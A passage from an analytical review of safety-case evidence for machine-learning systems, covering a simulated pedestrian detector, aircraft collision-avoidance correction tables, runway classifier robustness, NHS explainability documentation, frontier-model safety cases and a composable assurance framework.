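Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 involve the construction worker. The published counts imply that the system misses him in about 9 percent of images taken within 50 metres, which is over the limit, although the average for all three people is well below it. The team had trained the anomaly detector on people in casual and business clothes, so it probably rejected him because of his work clothes. The paper calls children the most troublesome group and shows that they meet the limits, but does not repeat the calculation for the construction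 worker. His results cast doubt on the claim that the system recognises pedestrians whatever their appearance, and the people most affected may be those who work on roads. SMIRK also keeps ignoring an object once the anomaly detector has rejected it, so one wrong rejection can prevent braking altogether.

The tests of the complete system look better. The car braked in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, including four with the construction worker, and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres away. The car never braked for a geometric shape. When the team repeated the scenarios with slightly different speeds and distances, the car again braked only for pedestrians. But the team chose the scenarios to cover combinations of conditions, not by sampling real driving at random. Even with random samples, 50 successes would only show with 95 percent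 confidence that the car fails to brake in less than 6 percent of cases.

The team provided no formal proofs, because they considered formal methods too immature for such a complex network. They also provided no explanations of the network's outputs, and left adversarial attacks to future work. ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard they followed, does not cover deliberate attacks.

The least developed claim is that the system rejects anything unlike its training data. The evidence covers only five geometric shapes, and one of them, the cylinder, was already in the training data. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* acknowledges that using a simulator limits this evidence, because only scripted objects appear on the road. A real road might have deer, bins and posters of people.

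### Checking every input of a collision-avoidance system

Much stronger evidence is possible for aircraft collision avoidance, where the networks have few inputs and a reference table already gives the right advice. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* uses both facts to correct every mistake in advance:

1. Train a network to imitate the reference table.
2. Run the network on every combination of inputs in the table.
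3. Wherever its advice is wrong, store the inputs and the right advice in a correction table.
4. In flight, round the current situation to the nearest combination and look it up in the correction table. If it has no entry, use the network's advice.

The paper does this for two simplified open-source systems.

| | Advice to turn | Advice to climb or descend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
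| Inputs per network | 3 | 4 |
| Combinations per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share the network gets right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size with correction table | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Reference tables alone would need at least 4 GiB, while a current flight management computer has 512 MB of memory.

The developers claim exact agreement with the reference table at about 38.6 million input combinations. They checked every one, so they needed no evidence about robustness or explanations. EASA asks in its guidance for a limit on how much worse a network may perform on new inputs than on its training data. Here the training data contain every allowed combination, so there are no new inputs and the difference is zero. With a much worse network, the advice would be equally correct, but the correction table would be larger.

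The guarantee covers only the grid points. The turning system's grid has distances of 2,000 and 3,000 feet but none between them, so an aircraft 2,400 feet away gets the advice for 2,000. The original table-based systems instead blend the values of neighbouring points. An earlier version of the method divided the input space into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to check the advice throughout each box, but only for a single pair of speeds and a single time to closest approach. A safety case for the new version needs side-claims that rounding to a grid point never leads to dangerous advice and that the reference table is right. The check should also run on the aircraft's hardware, because arithmetic rounding can differ between chips.

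The full system would be harder to fit on an aircraft. The simplified turning system assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second. The paper estimates that realistic ranges of speed and distance would give about 1.2 billion combinations per network. A computer could still check them all, but if 40 networks each got 0.35 percent wrong, storing the corrections would take more than 2 GB, even at the 13 bytes per entry that the paper proposes.

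The method cannot work for images. Even the norm ball around one small image of a digit contains more than $10^{1100}$ images, and no reference table gives the right label for every possible image.

### A runway-object classifier

For a network that processes camera images, developers can at best verify limited sets of changes to particular images. In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) used a verifier to do this for an image classifier that Airbus is developing for use during taxiing. They assessed its robustness to noise, changes in brightness and contrast, and some combinations of these.

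Finding the largest change that a network can withstand normally takes many runs of the verifier. Elboher and colleagues needed nearly 60 percent fewer because one result often makes other runs unnecessary. If the label stays the same for all brightness changes up to 0.2, it also stays the same for all changes up to 0.1. If a counterexample exists within 0.3, one also exists within 0.4. A proof about combined changes can save even more runs. For example, a proof for noise up to 0.01 together with brightness changes up to 0.2 covers every pair of smaller limits.

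They found the network considerably more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast. This follows partly from how the perturbations are defined. If a brightness change adds the same amount to every pixel, all brightness changes up to 0.1 lie inside the norm ball of radius 0.1. A network that withstands all noise up to some limit must therefore withstand brightness changes up to the same limit, but the reverse is not true.

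The brightness result may matter more for taxiing, because sun and cloud affect the whole image, while real sensor noise is unlikely to form the most harmful pattern. To use either result in a safety case, Airbus would need to know how much the light varies at the airports where the aircraft will operate, and how the aircraft responds to a wrong label.

### Explanations in NHS safety documents

*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* relies on explanations instead. NHS standards already require a hazard log, a clinical safety case and monitoring after release, but don't specify what these should contain about how an AI model reaches its outputs. The proposed framework has five checkpoints, each adding explanations to an existing type of document.

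| Checkpoint | Explanation output | Document |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard identification | overall feature rankings, such as SHAP summaries, and checks for bias | hazard log |
| Validation and verification | SHAP or LIME scores for single cases, and counterfactual checks | clinical risk management file |
| Clinical evaluation | heat maps, and clinicians' reviews of whether they are usable | clinical evaluation report |
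| Risk control | a summary of the findings, linked to the safety arguments | clinical safety case |
| Monitoring after release | changes in the explanations over time | surveillance plan and reports |

Suppose a hospital applies the framework to a model that predicts sepsis, and a SHAP summary ranks "blood culture ordered" highest. Doctors order this test when they already suspect an infection, so the safety officer could log the hazard that the model may raise the alarm only after doctors have noticed the problem. Attributions are well suited to identifying possible hazards like this one.

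At the fourth checkpoint, explanations help justify the claim that the remaining risk is acceptable. They must be faithful to the network to do this, but the framework's list of evidence doesn't include a test of fidelity. The closest items are the sensitivity and counterfactual checks at the second checkpoint, which are meant to verify that safety measures work.

The fifth checkpoint could be the most useful because a hospital can calculate explanations immediately but may not learn for days whether a prediction was right. A sudden change in the explanations could prompt a review before the errors become apparent. Retraining can also change the rankings, so the hospital would first have to measure how much they normally vary.

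The framework is a conceptual proposal, and its worked example is a simulated sepsis warning system. The ventilation study gives better evidence of what explanations can contribute because it used a trained network and real patient records.

### Safety cases for general-purpose models

Safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, rely mainly on tests of what a model can do. For example, a developer might try to get a model to carry out a cyberattack and conclude from its failures that it is unable to. As with a failed adversarial attack, the strength of this inability argument is limited by how thoroughly the developer searched for counterexamples.

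Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise these safety cases from the viewpoint of safety engineering. They object that developers present a model as safe because release testing found no problems. In aerospace, they argue, systems are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, and tests such as firing birds at an engine are only one step. They want safety cases to also cover training decisions, such as changes meant to limit what a model can contribute to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also criticise a published template for linking evidence directly to the claim of "no risk of novel Cyberattack", without an argument for why the evidence supports it.

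The comparison with aerospace supports only part of this criticism. An engineer can use a fan blade's shape and material to calculate what load it will withstand, but nobody can calculate a model's behaviour from a decision about its training, so someone still has to test whether the decision had the intended effect. Evidence about training is still useful because testers can use it to decide what to test. If developers removed texts about pathogens from the training data, testers can check whether the model learned the same facts from other texts.

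*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the possible evidence into seven families: mechanistic evidence, which concerns a model's internal workings, formal methods, test results, comparisons, expert judgement, field data and evidence from models of the system. But Lee and colleagues also write that the internal mechanisms of large networks are "not interpretable in causal or mechanistic terms". Developers can therefore include mechanistic evidence in a safety case for a large model, but they have little of it.

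Lee and colleagues describe two further problems with evidence about robustness. First, many tasks have no agreed right answer. In their case study, a system for evaluating government tenders, two competent officials might rank the same bids differently. Astuteness has no clear meaning for such a task. In these cases, developers often compare the new system with the one it replaces and claim only that it is no worse. Second, a company may build its product on another company's model, which can change without notice. Earlier attack results would then be about a different network.

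*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) raises the concern that a safety case can read well even when the people responsible do not understand it. Developers work under time pressure and increasingly use AI to write the documents. The paper proposes adding two documents to a safety case. The first would show that the argument is coherent, rests on facts, uses simplifications that are "true enough" for the decision, and agrees with outside knowledge or explains why it does not. The decision-maker would use the second to show that they can explain and challenge the argument, and to list what they do not understand.

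The check on simplifications would be valuable for robustness evidence because someone would have to identify and defend each one. For example, norm balls simplify "images that look the same", and the blended images in the steering study simplify fog. The list of things the decision-maker does not understand would also show when a safety case has no evidence about a model's internal workings.

Barrett and colleagues tried their method on two scenarios. In one, a fictional robotics company wants to use an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. Applying the method led them to improve the safety case and the system design. They also devised tests of the decision-maker's understanding, but nobody has taken them yet. Such a company would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, but Barrett and colleagues say frontier developers do not currently make these available.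 Without one, the company has to argue about the model's safety without seeing its weights, training data or internal test results.

### The Composable Assurance Framework

When models change often, it helps to record which version a claim is about. Xiaofei Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes the Composable Assurance Framework, which attaches machine-readable claims to datasets, models and other components. Each claim consists of a property, a description, a metric, a value, evidence and context. In one example, the claim is that an image classifier has 85 percent accuracy under AutoAttack with an $L_2$ radius of 0.5, and the evidence includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the model and a link to the test log. If developers change a component, the software rechecks its claims and everything that depends on them.

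The framework also has rules for combining claims. In one example, two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on each answer. The rule gives the pair the lower score, 0.6, which Xiaofei Zhao calls conservative. But if the scores are accuracies under attack, the true figure could be lower. Out of 100 images, the first model withstands attacks on 80 and the second on 60, and the two groups may have only 40 images in common. On each of the other 60, an attacker can fool at least one model, and the fooled model may win the vote if it is more confident, so the pair might withstand attacks on only 40 images. Software that applied this rule automatically would overstate robustness, so developers should prove each rule or attack the combined system directly.

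The framework's case study is a chatbot that answers questions from a collection of documents. Combining 8,000 documents rated 95 percent accurate with 2,000 rated 80 percent accurate gives a claim of 92 percent accuracy overall. Another claim is that training converged for the model that searches the documents. After release, monitoring software checks a sample of answers for factual errors. When the error rate rises from 2 to 5 percent, the software alerts the engineers and restores the previous version.

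These claims do not concern robustness to attack or the model's internal workings, although the paper lists robustness scores and "the absence of deceptive circuits" among the properties that the framework can record. The absence of deceptive circuits would be easy to record, but no known method can establish it for a large model.

### Which evidence the cases supply

The table compares what each case relies on with the evidence that it names or considers but does not supply.

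| Case | Main evidence | Named or considered, but not supplied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SMIRK | tests on simulated images and in simulated driving | formal proofs, explanations, adversarial attacks |
| Safety Nets | comparison with a reference table at every grid point | a guarantee between grid points |
| NHS framework | a simulated example | explanations from a live system |
| Frontier models | tests of capabilities, comparisons with existing systems | an account of internal mechanisms |
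| Composable framework's chatbot | document accuracy, training logs, error rate in use | robustness scores, absence of deceptive mechanisms |

Test results are the most common evidence. Several cases also depend on a safeguard outside the main network, such as SMIRK's anomaly detector, the correction table for aircraft, or the chatbot's automatic return to an earlier version. Such a safeguard needs as much scrutiny as the network. For example, SMIRK's anomaly detector fixed the false alarms but caused most of the failures to detect construction workers.

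Safety cases most often lack explanations and evidence about internal mechanisms. One likely reason is that no test fails without them. SMIRK's developers, for example, gave interpretability medium priority but set no requirement for it. They did set requirements for robustness, so they had to report results for it. Where a safety argument depends on an explanation, developers should set a requirement for that explanation that a test could show is unmet.

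SMIRK's test results also do not provide a probability of failure in use, which the underwater study attempted to calculate. The team chose the mix of pedestrians to resemble fatal accidents in Sweden, then added more women to reduce a possible gender bias. The 3.2 percent miss rate therefore applies to that mix, not to the pedestrians the system would encounter on ordinary drives. Estimating the rate for ordinary drives would require an operational profile, in which the construction worker would have much more weight on a road with frequent repairs.
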